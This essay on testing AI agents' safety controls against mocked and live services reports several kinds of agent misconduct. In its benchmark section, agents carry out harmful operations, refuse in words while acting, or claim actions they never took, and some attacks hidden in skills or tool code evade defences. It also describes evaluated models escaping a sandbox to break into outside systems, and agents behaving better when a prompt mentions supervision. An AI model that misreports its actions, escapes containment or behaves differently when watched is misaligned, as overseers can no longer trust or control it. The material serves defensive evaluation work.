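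Most fixed stubs and emulators give exactly one response after each trace, so to match them the live service has to give that same response every time. Message IDs and times will always differ, so the tester has to decide which responses count as equal. If that rule is too loose, it can hide real differences, as it can when matching recorded requests.

Ioco compares responses rather than stored data. When Azurite restores an empty container and Azure restores a full one, both return the same response. The difference appears only if the trace also includes a later read of a file from the container. In theory ioco covers that longer trace too, but the number of traces can be infinite, so a real test suite includes only the reads that somebody thought to add.

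Calls missing from the mock are a bigger gap. *Towards an I/O Conformance Testing Theory for Software Product Lines* (2015) points out that an implementation may respond in any way to an input that the specification leaves out, because no test covers it. Gmail could therefore conform to a mock that has no "batchDelete", even though Gmail supports that call. An emulator that returns an error for unsupported calls is better, because the error counts as the expected response and a test can detect that Gmail succeeds instead.

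Testers can also use a test account to infer that production conforms to the mock. Janssen and Tretmans state a rule that implies that if production conforms to the test account, and the test account conforms to the mock, then production conforms to the mock. Testers usually check only whether the test account conforms to the mock, but production may still differ from the test account, for example because the worker's mailbox has a different retention rule.

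### A pending deletion

Suppose an undo control restores a deleted Azure container by creating it again under its old name and copying the files back. The tester runs the same trace on the emulator and on Azure, with responses in italics:

σ = create, *created*, delete, *accepted*, create

out(Azurite after σ) = {*created*}

out(Azure after σ) = {*created*, *conflict*}

Azure can return a conflict error while the deletion is pending, so it doesn't conform to Azurite on this trace. The undo control passed its tests on Azurite without receiving that error.

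The repaired mock has to be able to return any number of conflicts in a row. If it can only return one conflict and then succeed, it fails on a slightly longer trace, because Azure may return a second conflict on the next attempt. The developer also has to decide how the control should handle repeated conflicts, for instance by retrying for ten minutes and then alerting the worker.

A single live run may not reveal any of this, because if Azure finishes the deletion quickly, it returns *created*, just as Azurite does. The tester should make the second create call immediately and repeat the trace. Even then, ioco does not model time, so it can specify that a conflict may occur but not how long it may last. An undo routine that gives up after 30 seconds depends on that duration.

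### Waiting for nothing to happen

When the worker rejects a deletion, nothing should happen. Ioco treats the absence of output as an output, called quiescence. Without this rule, a service that never responded would conform to every specification.

In practice, testers wait until a time limit passes, then conclude that nothing will happen. *Time for Quiescence* (Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues, 2025) gives this practice a formal basis. The tester chooses a limit *M* before which any output has to arrive, and the test records quiescence if none does. It proves that adding this clock to an untimed model doesn't change which implementations pass.

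The proof adds the limit to both the implementation and the specification, so no output can arrive late. Gmail doesn't guarantee this. If the limit *M* is 10 seconds and a deletion takes a minute to appear, the test wrongly records that the rejected call had no effect, because it stops checking 50 seconds before the message disappears.

*M* is therefore an assumption about the live service that the tester can measure. One way is to run the same deletion with the control switched off, note how long the effect takes to appear, and then wait several times longer than the slowest case. The tester also has to check the mailbox when the wait ends, because a late deletion may not produce a message that the test would detect.

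### Benchmarks that inspect real effects

Some agent benchmarks already check what happened to the system instead of trusting the agent's account. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) runs agents in OpenClaw on a real Ubuntu operating system. Its 819 harmful test cases consist of 117 basic ones and 702 variants that disguise the request or change its context. After each conversation, a checking agent runs inspection commands, such as one that shows whether the firewall is on. One model then judges the tested agent's reply, another judges the state of the system, and a recovery agent restores the system.

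On the basic cases, the six models carried out between 40.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 71.5% (DeepSeek V3.2) of the harmful operations. In 2.9–4.8% of cases, the agent refused in its reply even though the operation had gone through. In another 4.6–6.0%, it claimed to have done something it hadn't done.

In Zhang and colleagues' totals, the two kinds of mismatch roughly cancel out. Judged by replies alone, Claude's rate would have been 42.4% instead of 40.6%, and DeepSeek V3.2's would have stayed at 71.5%. For all six models, the reply-only rate is practically the same as the true one or slightly higher, so the totals don't support the paper's conclusion that judging only the replies makes agents look safer than they are. But a test of a safety control has to get each case right, even if the errors cancel out in the average.

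Mismatches also matter more once a control is working. In a smaller experiment, the researchers told the agent to state the concrete effect of each action before taking it, and to refuse if the effect was harmful. Claude's rate of harmful operations fell from 40.6% to 10.0%, but cases where it refused but the operation still happened fell only from 3.2% to 2.3%. A tester who relied on the agent's replies would therefore have missed about 8% of the harmful operations without the instruction and about 23% with it.

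These small percentages are rough. When people relabelled 351 cases, they disagreed with the judge of replies on 4.0% and with the judge of system state on 2.0%. Errors of that size could account for a fair share of the mismatches.

#### Effects that disappear before the end

LITMUS compares the system's state before and after a conversation, so it can miss damage that is no longer there when the conversation ends. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script that creates a forbidden folder that a later step deletes. The log shows only that the agent ran the script, and the final state no longer contains the folder.

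The RAS-Eval benchmark has 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks. Its rules are written in linear temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "this folder never exists". During a run, the harness records every tool call and the facts about the system that the rules mention. A standard verification program then checks the record against the rules in about 0.3 seconds.

To test whether watching the whole run was necessary, the researchers judged the same runs again with less information. The table shows how many attacks the checker counted as successful.

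| What the checker could use | All attacks | Text in a tool's result | Text in a tool's description | Code in a skill | Code in a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and state throughout the run | 93.8% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Log and final state | 73.9% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 20.0% | 96.5% |
| Log only | 47.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

Almost all of the 20-point drop from the first row to the second comes from attacks hidden in a skill, a package of instructions and code that an agent can install. For attacks that work through text, checking the final state gives nearly the same rate, so the overall drop isn't a general estimate of what final-state checks miss. But averages again hide some errors, because for text in a tool's result, the rate moved by only half a point while the verdict changed in 8.5% of runs.

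The log records only the agent's requests and the results returned, so by itself it cannot reveal an attack hidden in a tool's code.

Fu and colleagues also show why fixed rules are better than a model reading the transcript. They made four changes that left the agent's actions intact, such as adding a sentence claiming the run was secure. At least one of these changed a model judge's security verdict in 25.4% of runs. For a judging agent that could inspect the restored system, the verdict changed in 40.9% of runs.

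RAS-Eval, however, still mocks some outside services. It uses real web search and weather services, but a bank transfer or hotel booking only changes a local file. The checker accurately reports the change to that file, but a real bank might have handled the transfer differently.

#### Runs that never reach the danger

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) gives agents a real shell, file system and browser in a container, along with locally hosted copies of GitLab and two other web applications. Language models play colleagues and customers. The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand and expanded them to 356. A script checks the final state for specific damage, and GPT-4.1 judges the agent's actions and reasoning.

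The judge found unsafe behaviour in 49–73% of the runs that reached a risky point, depending on the model. The 50–86% range that Li and colleagues quote covers only tasks where the user means no harm. In 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's tasks, the judge rated the run safe although the script found concrete damage.

According to the judge, 35–49% of runs failed before reaching the risky point, typically because the agent couldn't log in, navigate a website or use a tool correctly. These figures are probably too high. Two experts who reviewed a sample of GPT-4o's runs put only 21% in this group, compared with the judge's 42%, and found twice as many unsafe runs as the judge did. Because runs can fail this early, a live test needs a third verdict besides pass and fail. If the agent never attempts the deletion, the approval step is "not exercised". A script should decide this by checking for the attempted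 call.

#### What these benchmarks leave out

All three benchmarks are good models for observing effects, but they omit most of what a live test must check. None of them checks an agent's permissions on an outside service such as Gmail, measures how long a stop command takes, or tests whether a user can undo an action. Zhang and colleagues restore the system between cases, but that tests only the benchmark's own reset. The benchmarks also don't check whether a real service has changed since an earlier test.

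*LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "mockability bias" for choosing tasks because they are easy to imitate and verify. The benchmark includes changes to the environment during a run, but it uses 22 mocked services, and only 12 of its 134 cases concern safety. Live tests can have a similar bias. A rejected deletion is easy to test, but a batch that stops halfway takes more work to set up, so testers may well skip it.

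### A test specification for the mail agent

Suppose the mail agent now uses Gmail's trash call, which moves messages to the bin. Its developer wants to claim that no message leaves the inbox without the worker's approval, that at most five more messages leave after the worker presses stop, and that every removed message can be restored unchanged. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

The test account has the same retention rules as the worker's account. It holds 5,000 invented messages, each with its own random string, including 400 newsletters and 12 invoices. The tester saves a list of every message with its contents, folder and labels. A separate read-only credential, which the agent can't reach, lets the tester inspect the mailbox without using the agent's tools.

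In the first run, with the approval step switched off, the tester asks the agent to clear out the old newsletters and confirms that some move. If the slowest takes 40 seconds to disappear from the inbox, the tester might set *M* to five minutes. The tester then resets the mailbox and compares it with the saved list. This comparison is worth making after every reset, because LITMUS's reset commands failed in 10 of 351 human-reviewed cases.

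With the approval switched on, the main rule in RAS-Eval's logic is

G(*missing* → O *approved*)

G means "at every moment" and O means "now or at some earlier moment". So whenever a given message is missing from the inbox, the worker must already have approved its removal. A script checks the rule throughout the run, in case the agent removes a message and later puts it back.

#### Permissions and routes

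Some benchmarks mock the credentials as well as the backend. *Position* (2026), a paper on keeping agents controllable, plants only synthetic secrets in a container to see whether an agent takes them. This tests the agent's conduct but not what a real credential would let it do.

For the live check, the agent gets a token with exactly the permissions it will have in production. An account owner's token is often easier to obtain, but it may allow much more. The tester should also look for every credential on the machine the agent will really use. With the approval step turned off, a script uses each credential to try permitted and forbidden calls on disposable messages, and Gmail itself must reject the forbidden ones.

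To find every route, the tester starts from the effect rather than from the agent's list of tools. A message might disappear through "trash", "delete", "batchDelete", a call that removes a whole thread, a mail filter, or a shell command that contacts Gmail directly. The tester tries each one and checks that the approval step holds it or Gmail rejects it.

An ordinary-looking tool can also contain a hidden way to delete mail. Fu and colleagues tested ClawGuard, a defence that checks calls before they run, and found that attacks hidden in a tool's code still succeeded in every case with both models. The tester should therefore run every installed tool, including those that supposedly have nothing to do with deletion, and watch the mailbox.

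#### Rejected calls

The agent asks to remove 40 newsletters and the worker rejects the request. The tester waits for *M*, then uses the read-only credential to compare the mailbox with the saved list. The test fails if any message is missing, whatever the agent says in its reply.

The tester repeats this for an approval that expires and for one where the approval screen fails to load. Both should have the same result as a rejection.

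#### Changes after approval

In a real mailbox, new mail arrives and people move messages while the worker reads the approval screen. The agent can then act on something that has changed since somebody checked it, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) studies the problem in agents and proposes three remedies: rewriting the prompt, halting a run when it reaches a risky pair of calls, and merging the two calls into one. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the remedies together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks, so two-thirds of the flawed runs remained. Merging the calls also doesn't help when a person's approval comes between them, because the gap lasts until the person answers.

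The gap can also be very short. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines web pages that change after a browser agent has chosen what to click but before the click takes effect. If the mail agent works through a browser, checking the page before each step won't fully close the gap.

For the live check, the tester waits until the approval screen lists the 40 newsletters, then stars one, adds a reply to the thread of another, and moves an invoice into the same folder before approving. The agent may remove only messages that were on the list. A sensible rule would require a new approval for the two changed items, but the developer has to decide this before the test.

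#### Late effects, retries and half-finished batches

A simple mock answers each call once, immediately and completely. To test what happens when Gmail doesn't, the tester puts a proxy (a program that relays traffic) between the agent and Gmail. The proxy forwards a call to trash a message, then drops Gmail's reply. The message is now in the trash, but the agent's software times out and may send the call again.

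Moving the same message to the bin twice is harmless unless the worker has restored it in between, so the tester restores it before the retry arrives. If the agent can also send mail, the tester should retry a send too and count the copies that arrive, because a second copy can't be taken back.

To test a partial failure, the tester cuts the connection after 25 of 40 approved removals. The agent's log, its report to the worker and the mailbox should all show the same 25 messages as moved. If the agent can't tell which messages moved, it should say so and check before trying again. The benchmarks above don't report tests of this kind. The best evidence for including one comes from ordinary software, such as the Flink case, in which repeated requests overloaded another system.

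#### Long runs and stopping

Yue's agent followed her instruction on a small inbox but lost the instruction on a large one. The live run should therefore use the full 5,000 messages and the production context settings, and continue until the harness has compacted the conversation at least once. The tester then repeats the rejected call. With a large mailbox, the tester can also see whether the approval screen lists all 400 newsletters or only the first page of results.

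To test stopping, somebody who didn't build the control sends a stop message from a phone, in their own words, while the agent is removing messages. The time that matters runs from sending the message to the last change in the mailbox:

*T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃

Here *t*₁ is the time until the harness acts on the message, *t*₂ is the time the harness then takes to stop sending calls, and *t*₃ is the time Gmail needs to finish the work it has already accepted. A mocked test can measure the first two fairly well if its calls take a realistic amount of time, but *t*₃ depends on Gmail.

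If the agent removes two messages a second and *T* is 6 seconds, it will remove about 12 messages after the worker presses stop, which exceeds the developer's limit of five. Slowing the agent might be an easier fix than speeding up the stop command.

#### Restoration, logs and drift

After an undo, the tester checks each restored message's random string, attachments, labels, thread and read status against the saved list. The tester also tries the undo near the end of the bin's retention period, because restoring everything within a minute doesn't show how long the worker has to notice a mistake.

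The tester checks that every change in the mailbox has a log entry and that every entry recording a successful removal has a matching change. Checking only the log entries would miss unlogged changes, as RAS-Eval's log-only results show.

Finally, the tester saves the traces and repeats them later to detect drift. A change in how Gmail responds can invalidate earlier passes, even if the agent's code hasn't changed. The tester should also repeat the agent runs when the harness changes. When Zhang and colleagues moved their basic tests from OpenClaw to another harness, GPT-5.3-Codex's rate of harmful operations fell from 58% to 34%, while Qwen3.6-plus's rose from 56% to 76%.

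The complete specification has one line for each check.

| Check | The mail agent passes if | Failure class |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and permissions | Gmail refuses every forbidden call from every credential the agent can reach | Excess permission |
| Rejected calls | The mailbox is unchanged after *M* | Failed enforcement |
| Routes | The approval step holds, or Gmail refuses, every way of removing a message | Call that the control doesn't see |
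| Changes after approval | Only listed messages move, and changed ones need a new approval | Outdated approval |
| Delays and retries | Each approval has one effect, and restored messages stay restored | Late or duplicate effect |
| Partial failures and time-outs | The log, the report and the mailbox agree on what moved | Unknown outcome |
| Volume and run length | Approval still works after compaction, and the screen lists every message | Control lost at scale |
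| Stopping | No more than five messages move after the stop message | Slow or unrecognised stop |
| Restoration | Every saved field matches | Incomplete undo |
| Logs | Log entries and mailbox changes match in both directions | Missing or false record |
| Drift | Every response is still in the mock's set | Outdated mock |

Suppose the agent passes every check except the one on retries. In the live test, a call to trash message 212 took effect, but no reply reached the agent. The worker restored the message, and the agent then repeated the call and removed it again. The mock always answers a trash call with *success*, so the tester adds the lost reply as a possible outcome and confirms that the same failure occurs there. The developer changes the agent's software to look up a message after a time-out, and to ask the worker again if the message is back in the inbox. The tester reruns the whole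 mocked suite, then repeats the retry check on Gmail.

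## How can live tests be run safely, and how many are enough?

A live test of a safety control can cause the harm the control is meant to prevent. If the mail agent's approval step fails during a test on the worker's own account, the worker loses the mail. Isolating a test doesn't always contain it. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, models in an isolated cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

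### Limiting the damage

Every precaution that makes a live test safer also makes it less like real use.

| Precaution | What it limits | What the test can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Test account | Loss of real data | Effects of the worker's own settings and history |
| Disposable objects in a real account | Loss to a few planted messages, if the agent keeps to them | How the agent treats real, untidy mail |
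| Narrow credentials | Calls that the token doesn't cover | What the production token would allow |
| Spending limit | Runaway loops and bills | Failures late in a long run |
| Read-only access | Changes to the mailbox | Deletion, stopping and undo |
| Human approval | Harm that the person recognises in time | What would have happened without that person |
| Gradual release | The number of people affected | Rare failures, until many people use the agent |

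Narrow credentials and human approval are safety controls themselves, so they can hide a failure in the control under test. Suppose the approval step wrongly lets a deletion through, but the test token doesn't allow deletion and Gmail refuses the call. The mailbox is unchanged, so a careless tester records a pass. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) make a similar point about human supervisors, who can mask a system's failures by stepping in, in *AI Sandboxes*, a framework for judging evidence from test environments. They want evaluators to report separately what the system achieved alone and with an operator's help. For the mail agent, a run in which the token's limits had to block a deletion should count as a failure of the approval step.

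Precautions that repair damage are better, where possible, than ones that prevent it. With a full copy of the test mailbox, the tester can let every call go through and restore the mailbox afterwards. Restoring the mailbox doesn't undo sent mail, because nobody can take back a message that has reached a customer. Even an agent on a test account can email a real person whose address appears in the invented data, so every address in that data should belong to the tester.

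Read-only access carries some risk too. The model's provider may receive whatever mail the agent reads, and an agent that also has a web tool could put private details into a search query.

### From a simulator to real work

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 agents on 1,072 generated scenarios with simulated tools and judged 47.1% of the runs unsafe on average. They accept that their simulator can't fully reproduce the ambiguity and unreliable tools of real deployments, and they propose three further steps:

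1. Add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator. For the mail agent, these could be lost replies and rate limits.
2. Move selected scenarios to sandboxed or staging versions of real applications, with their actual APIs. A Gmail test account is the nearest equivalent.
3. Run the agent in a few monitored real workflows, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences. A few colleagues might use the mail agent on their own inboxes.

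This order makes sense because it finds the easy faults where they do the least harm. But the third step can change the agent's behaviour if the agent's prompt mentions the supervision. Jia and colleagues ran every scenario with two prompts. The first told the agent that it was trusted to work independently, and the second stressed that actions outside normal operations were prohibited. The second prompt lowered the unsafe rate for most models. If a team adds "a supervisor is checking this trial" to the mail agent's prompt, the agent may well behave better during the trial than after it. The team should keep the production prompt and monitor the agent outside the conversation.

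The proposal also doesn't specify what a team has to show before moving to the next step. Singh and colleagues have a rule that helps with this. They list fifteen dimensions of evidence, including observability, timing fidelity and containment, and grade each one as strong, moderate, weak or absent for a particular claim. A claim *D* can't have better support than the weakest dimension it needs:

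support(*D*) = the lowest grade(*d*) among the dimensions *d* that *D* needs

One of their examples is an agent that does well in WebArena and ToolSandbox, which offer self-hosted websites and simulated tools. This evidence can be strong on observability and reproducibility. But if nobody has tested whether permission gates would contain the agent's authority on real accounts, support for the claim that the agent can use those accounts safely is "absent". The tester can claim only that the agent completes tasks with the authority it had in the sandbox.

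Suppose the mail agent's developer claims that undo restores every message. After 10,000 emulator runs, the evidence is strong on observability and reproducibility, weak on timing, and absent on transfer to Gmail. Another 10,000 emulator runs would not strengthen the claim. Fifty restores on a Gmail test account might raise the transfer grade to moderate. Timing would then be the weakest dimension, so the next test should measure Gmail's delays.

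The grades are judgements, and strong grades throughout don't prove that a control is safe. A team that wants a good result can also leave an inconvenient dimension off the list. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but the formula won't show the omission. I find the rule most useful for deciding what to test next.

### Choosing which tests run live

Running every test live is slow and expensive. Mazhar and colleagues' tool, ET, first runs each test on an emulator of the cloud service while a proxy records the calls, then decides whether to repeat the test on the real service. Developers can choose from three policies.

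The known-differences policy needs a list of operations that behave differently on the emulator. If a test uses any of them, ET discards the emulator's result and reruns the test on the cloud.

The safe-list policy doesn't need such a list. ET stores whole sequences of calls, with their parameters and responses, and ignores fields that always vary, such as timestamps. If a test produces a new sequence, ET reruns it on the cloud and adds the sequence to the safe list if the two results match. The next time a test produces that sequence, ET skips the cloud run. It compares whole sequences because some differences depend on the order of calls, such as when a caller deletes a container and immediately recreates it.

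Under the combined policy, a test stays on the emulator if it uses no operation known to differ between the emulator and the cloud. Otherwise, ET checks the safe list before running the test in the cloud.

Mazhar and colleagues measured the share of cloud calls that each policy saved, averaged over five successive versions of each project's code.

| Project | Cloud calls without ET | Known differences | Safe list | Combined |
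|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orleans | 117,905 | 29.4% | 0.4% | 29.6% |
| DurableTask | 79,654 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IdentityAzureTable | 9,860 | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Insights | 5,249 | 4.3% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Streamstone | 590 | 0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |

The combined policy saves an average of 55% of calls per project but only about 22% of all calls, because it saves the least on the two largest projects. The Streamstone figure also looks too high for a safe list that was empty at the first version, so it probably leaves out the run that filled the list.

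DurableTask's zero is correct. All its tests use an operation with a known difference, and most of them give different results on the emulator, so their sequences can't be added to the safe list. IdentityAzureTable's 100% is reliable only if the list of known differences is complete, and the fuzzer that produced the list may have missed some.

#### Why agents would save less

According to Mazhar and colleagues, the safe list works well only if a test makes its calls in a consistent order. Agents often vary the order. Suppose the mail agent makes ten choices during a task, each between two equally likely calls. That allows 1,024 sequences, so with 100 of them on the safe list, a new run has about a 10% chance of matching one. Exact matches would be even rarer if the agent also worded its own search queries.

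Rerunning an agent test on the cloud is also a problem, because the agent may take a different path and never make the call that prompted the rerun, whereas a conventional test makes much the same calls as it did on the emulator. The tester should therefore use a script to send the recorded calls to the test account and compare the results with the emulator's. Separate live runs can then show what the agent does with the real responses.

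Splitting a run into short sequences also helps, because a sequence such as "trash a message, restore it, read it" will recur in many runs, even if the agent handles the messages in a different order each time. Testing only short sequences would miss failures that build up over a long session, so a few full runs are still necessary.

ET needs two changes before anyone uses it for safety controls. The comparison has to include the stored data, or Azurite's empty "restored" container could get onto the safe list. Entries on the list also need an expiry date, because a real service may change at any time, and Mazhar and colleagues kept the versions of Azure and Azurite fixed.

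I would also run some tests live even where nobody knows of a difference between the mock and the real tool. For the mail agent, I would do this for the calls that remove or restore messages, because a mistake about how any of them behaves could defeat a control. Tests of a fixed decision rule can stay on the mock.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the worker rejects a deletion in *n* live runs and no message ever disappears. The failure rate could still be above zero. If the control fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

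(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

About 300 clean runs are therefore needed to support a failure rate below 1%.

| To support a failure rate below | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With one failure, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the same 1% claim takes roughly 475 runs. If the developer repairs the control after the failure, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different control.

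These numbers apply to things that vary between runs, such as the model's choices and Gmail's delays. Repeating one input 300 times to test a fixed rule wastes money.

A run counts only if it exercises the control. If 40% of the mail agent's runs end before it tries to delete anything, the tester needs 500 runs to get 300 that count.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose a tester repeats each of 30 tasks ten times. If all ten repeats of a task tend to end the same way, the 300 runs give little more information than 30 would, and the bound is close to 10%. NIST, the US standards institute, warns in its announcement *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of analysing benchmarks may rely on hidden assumptions and misstate the uncertainty. Treating these repeats as independent would do both. Adding tasks is usually better than adding repeats.

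A low failure rate per run can also make an agent seem safer than it is. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day with a 1% failure rate fails ten times a day on average. Attackers can try more than once, and an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. NIST says that testing agent hijacking over several attempts may give more realistic results.

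### Combining many mocked runs with a few live ones

A team that can afford 200 live runs may be able to afford 10,000 mocked ones. It can use the live runs to correct the mocked result by running the same 200 tasks both ways:

estimated live rate = mocked rate in the large sample + (live rate − mocked rate in the paired sample)

Suppose the control fails in 2.0% of the 10,000 mocked runs. In the 200 pairs, it fails nine times live (4.5%) and five times on the mock (2.5%). The estimated live failure rate is 2.0% + (4.5% − 2.5%) = 4.0%.

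The live runs alone would have given 4.5%. The correction lowers this because the 200 tasks were slightly harder than average, as their mocked rate of 2.5% shows.

This is the simplest form of a method called prediction-powered inference. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI bodies, mentions it as a way to make language models more reliable graders. In that use, a few human grades correct many automatic ones. The same arithmetic works when live runs correct mocked ones.

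#### When the correction helps

Let *M* be 1 if the control fails in a mocked run and 0 otherwise, and let *L* be the same for the live run. With *N* mocked runs and a separate set of *n* pairs, the variance of the estimate is

Var(*M*)/*N* + Var(*L* − *M*)/*n*

With 10,000 mocked runs, the first term is tiny. The second depends on whether the mock and the live service fail on the same tasks, since

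Var(*L* − *M*) = Var(*L*) + Var(*M*) − 2Cov(*L*, *M*)

| Method | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 live runs alone | 4.5% | 1.6–7.4% |
| Correction, if all five mocked failures also occur live | 4.0% | 2.0–6.0% |
| Correction, if none of the five occurs live | 4.0% | 0.3–7.7% |

In the best case, the 200 pairs are as informative as about 430 live runs. If the mock runs fail on entirely different tasks from the live runs, the correction is worse than ignoring the mock. The tester can tell which case applies by counting the failures that the mock and live runs share, although the intervals are crude with so few failures.

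The 200 tasks must also be a random sample of the tasks in the large mocked run. ET instead sends tests to the cloud when the emulator might be wrong, so using those tests for the correction would exaggerate the difference between mock and service. A team needs some live tests chosen by risk, to find faults, and others chosen at random, to estimate the rate.

#### Rare harms

The correction works badly for rare harms. Suppose the control fails in 0.1% of live runs, because Gmail occasionally loses a reply, and never fails on the mock. There is an 82% chance that 200 live runs contain no failure, in which case the correction and the estimated failure rate are both zero. The 3/*n* bound is less misleading here, because 200 clean live runs support only the claim that the rate is below 1.5%. The 10,000 mocked runs add no information about this failure, because the mock can't produce it.

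Causing a rare event on purpose often makes more sense than waiting for it. A proxy can drop Gmail's reply in every run, which shows how often the control fails when a reply goes missing. If the control fails in 20% of those runs, and production logs show that one call in 2,000 loses its reply, then missing replies make the control fail in about 0.01% of calls. This method takes far fewer live runs, but it covers only the faults that testers thought to cause.

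### When to test again

The results of a live test apply to the versions tested. Jia and colleagues call their results a snapshot of particular models, and Singh and colleagues warn that evidence goes out of date as cloud APIs and default settings change. How much of the test a team has to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | Example for the mail agent | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider releases a new version | Every run in which the model chooses the calls |
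| Tool | The developer adds a mail-filter tool | The search for routes around the approval step, then the agent runs |
| Permission | The token can now delete permanently | The forbidden calls, with every credential the agent can reach |
| Service | Gmail returns an error that the mock doesn't have | The mocked tests on a corrected mock, then the affected live checks |

An approval step that applies a fixed rule decides a given call the same way whichever model sends it, so earlier tests of those decisions remain valid when the model changes. Earlier tests of an instruction to "ask before deleting" no longer count as evidence, because they showed only whether the old model followed it. Teams that change models every few weeks therefore have a practical reason to enforce controls in software, since they would otherwise need another 300 clean runs after each change.

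Some changes are not announced. NAAIMES warns that a provider may change how it runs a model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save money, and that this can alter behaviour in ways average scores don't show. It advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact test code and all settings. For the mail agent, I would also repeat the saved Gmail calls every day and a small fixed set of agent runs every week. A difference in either would be a reason to repeat the full tests.

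When a team knows about a change in advance, it can compare the old and new versions directly. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, recommend "bridge" evaluations, which run the same reference agents under both set-ups, on the same tasks where possible. They would let a benchmark present the two versions as a linked series if all the scores shift by a similar amount and the ranking stays the same. That standard is too lenient for a safety control, because a rise in every agent's failure rate from 1% to 5% would meet it but could make the control unacceptable.

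A bridge also needs the old version, but Google won't keep an old version of Gmail running for one customer. The tester's saved calls and responses may be the only record of how the old version behaved.

### The objection that live tests are not reproducible

Live tests are arguably poor evidence because nobody can repeat them exactly. Search results change, services sometimes fail, and a failed test may have nothing to do with the agent. Zhu and colleagues agree that this matters for comparing models. BrowseComp, a test of web-browsing agents, depends on the state of the web when somebody runs it. BrowseComp-Plus gives every agent the same fixed collection of documents, which makes it much easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models.

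But Zhu and colleagues also argue that controlled and live evaluations complement each other because they support different claims. A tester comparing how well two models follow an approval instruction should remove Gmail's delays, because they interfere with the comparison. A test of whether the worker can stop the agent in time has to include the delays, because they affect the outcome, and even a perfectly repeatable test would be wrong every time without them. Zhu and colleagues write mainly about performance benchmarks and say that safety evaluations need further study, but I think their argument is stronger for safety controls, because many of them depend directly on the backend.

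The objection also applies more to passes than to failures. If a developer claims that no message leaves the inbox without approval, one well-recorded counterexample refutes the claim, even if it never happens again. A pass needs more careful interpretation, because Google's services may have had fewer problems than usual that day. Other testers can't repeat the same run, but they can repeat the procedure on another day and check whether the failure rate is similar.

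Exact repetition is still valuable for repairs, because a fault that appears once and vanishes is hard to fix. The tester should record every live call and response with its timestamp so that a developer can rebuild the failure on a mock.

### What official guidance asks for

Official bodies want tests to reflect real use, but they give little guidance on mocked tools. NAAIMES, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, asks for test conditions as close to real use as practical. It considers evaluation awareness a threat to this realism and asks evaluators to report any stated in the model's output. It also asks them to keep full logs, including interactions with the environment, and refers them to a joint paper on log analysis by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart.

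However, the guidance mainly covers automated tests of what models can do. It excludes agent evaluations and tests of safeguards from its scope, though it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. For matters such as sandbox configuration, it refers readers to other documents, including a draft from NIST. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on that draft until March 2026, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a later draft, which sets out a four-stage method for designing customised assessments, including those of agents. A company could use this method to plan a live stage, but the method is meant to be flexible and leaves organisations to set their own objectives.

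The European Union comes closest to requiring live tests. NAAIMES notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility and external validity, the latter meaning that results hold in real conditions. A developer who relies on mocked tools would presumably have to explain why the results carry over, and a paired live sample would be good evidence.

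In the meantime, developers can describe the test environment themselves. Zhu and colleagues want reports to include the versions of the environment and the harness, the retry rules, the resource limits and the uncertainty. Singh and colleagues add a record of every intervention. For the mail agent, a short statement could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tools | Emulated Gmail; real shell in a container |
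| Basis of the mock | Google's documentation, corrected against 60 live calls on 3 November |
| Known differences | The mock never loses a reply or limits requests |
| Live checks | Rejected deletions, on a test account with 5,000 messages |
| Live runs | 300, of which 262 reached a deletion attempt |
| Result | No failures in the 262 runs, which supports a failure rate below about 1.1% |
| Interventions | None; the tester owned every address in the account |
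| Versions | Model, harness, settings and token permissions, with dates |
| Retest | After any change to these versions, or any new response from Gmail |
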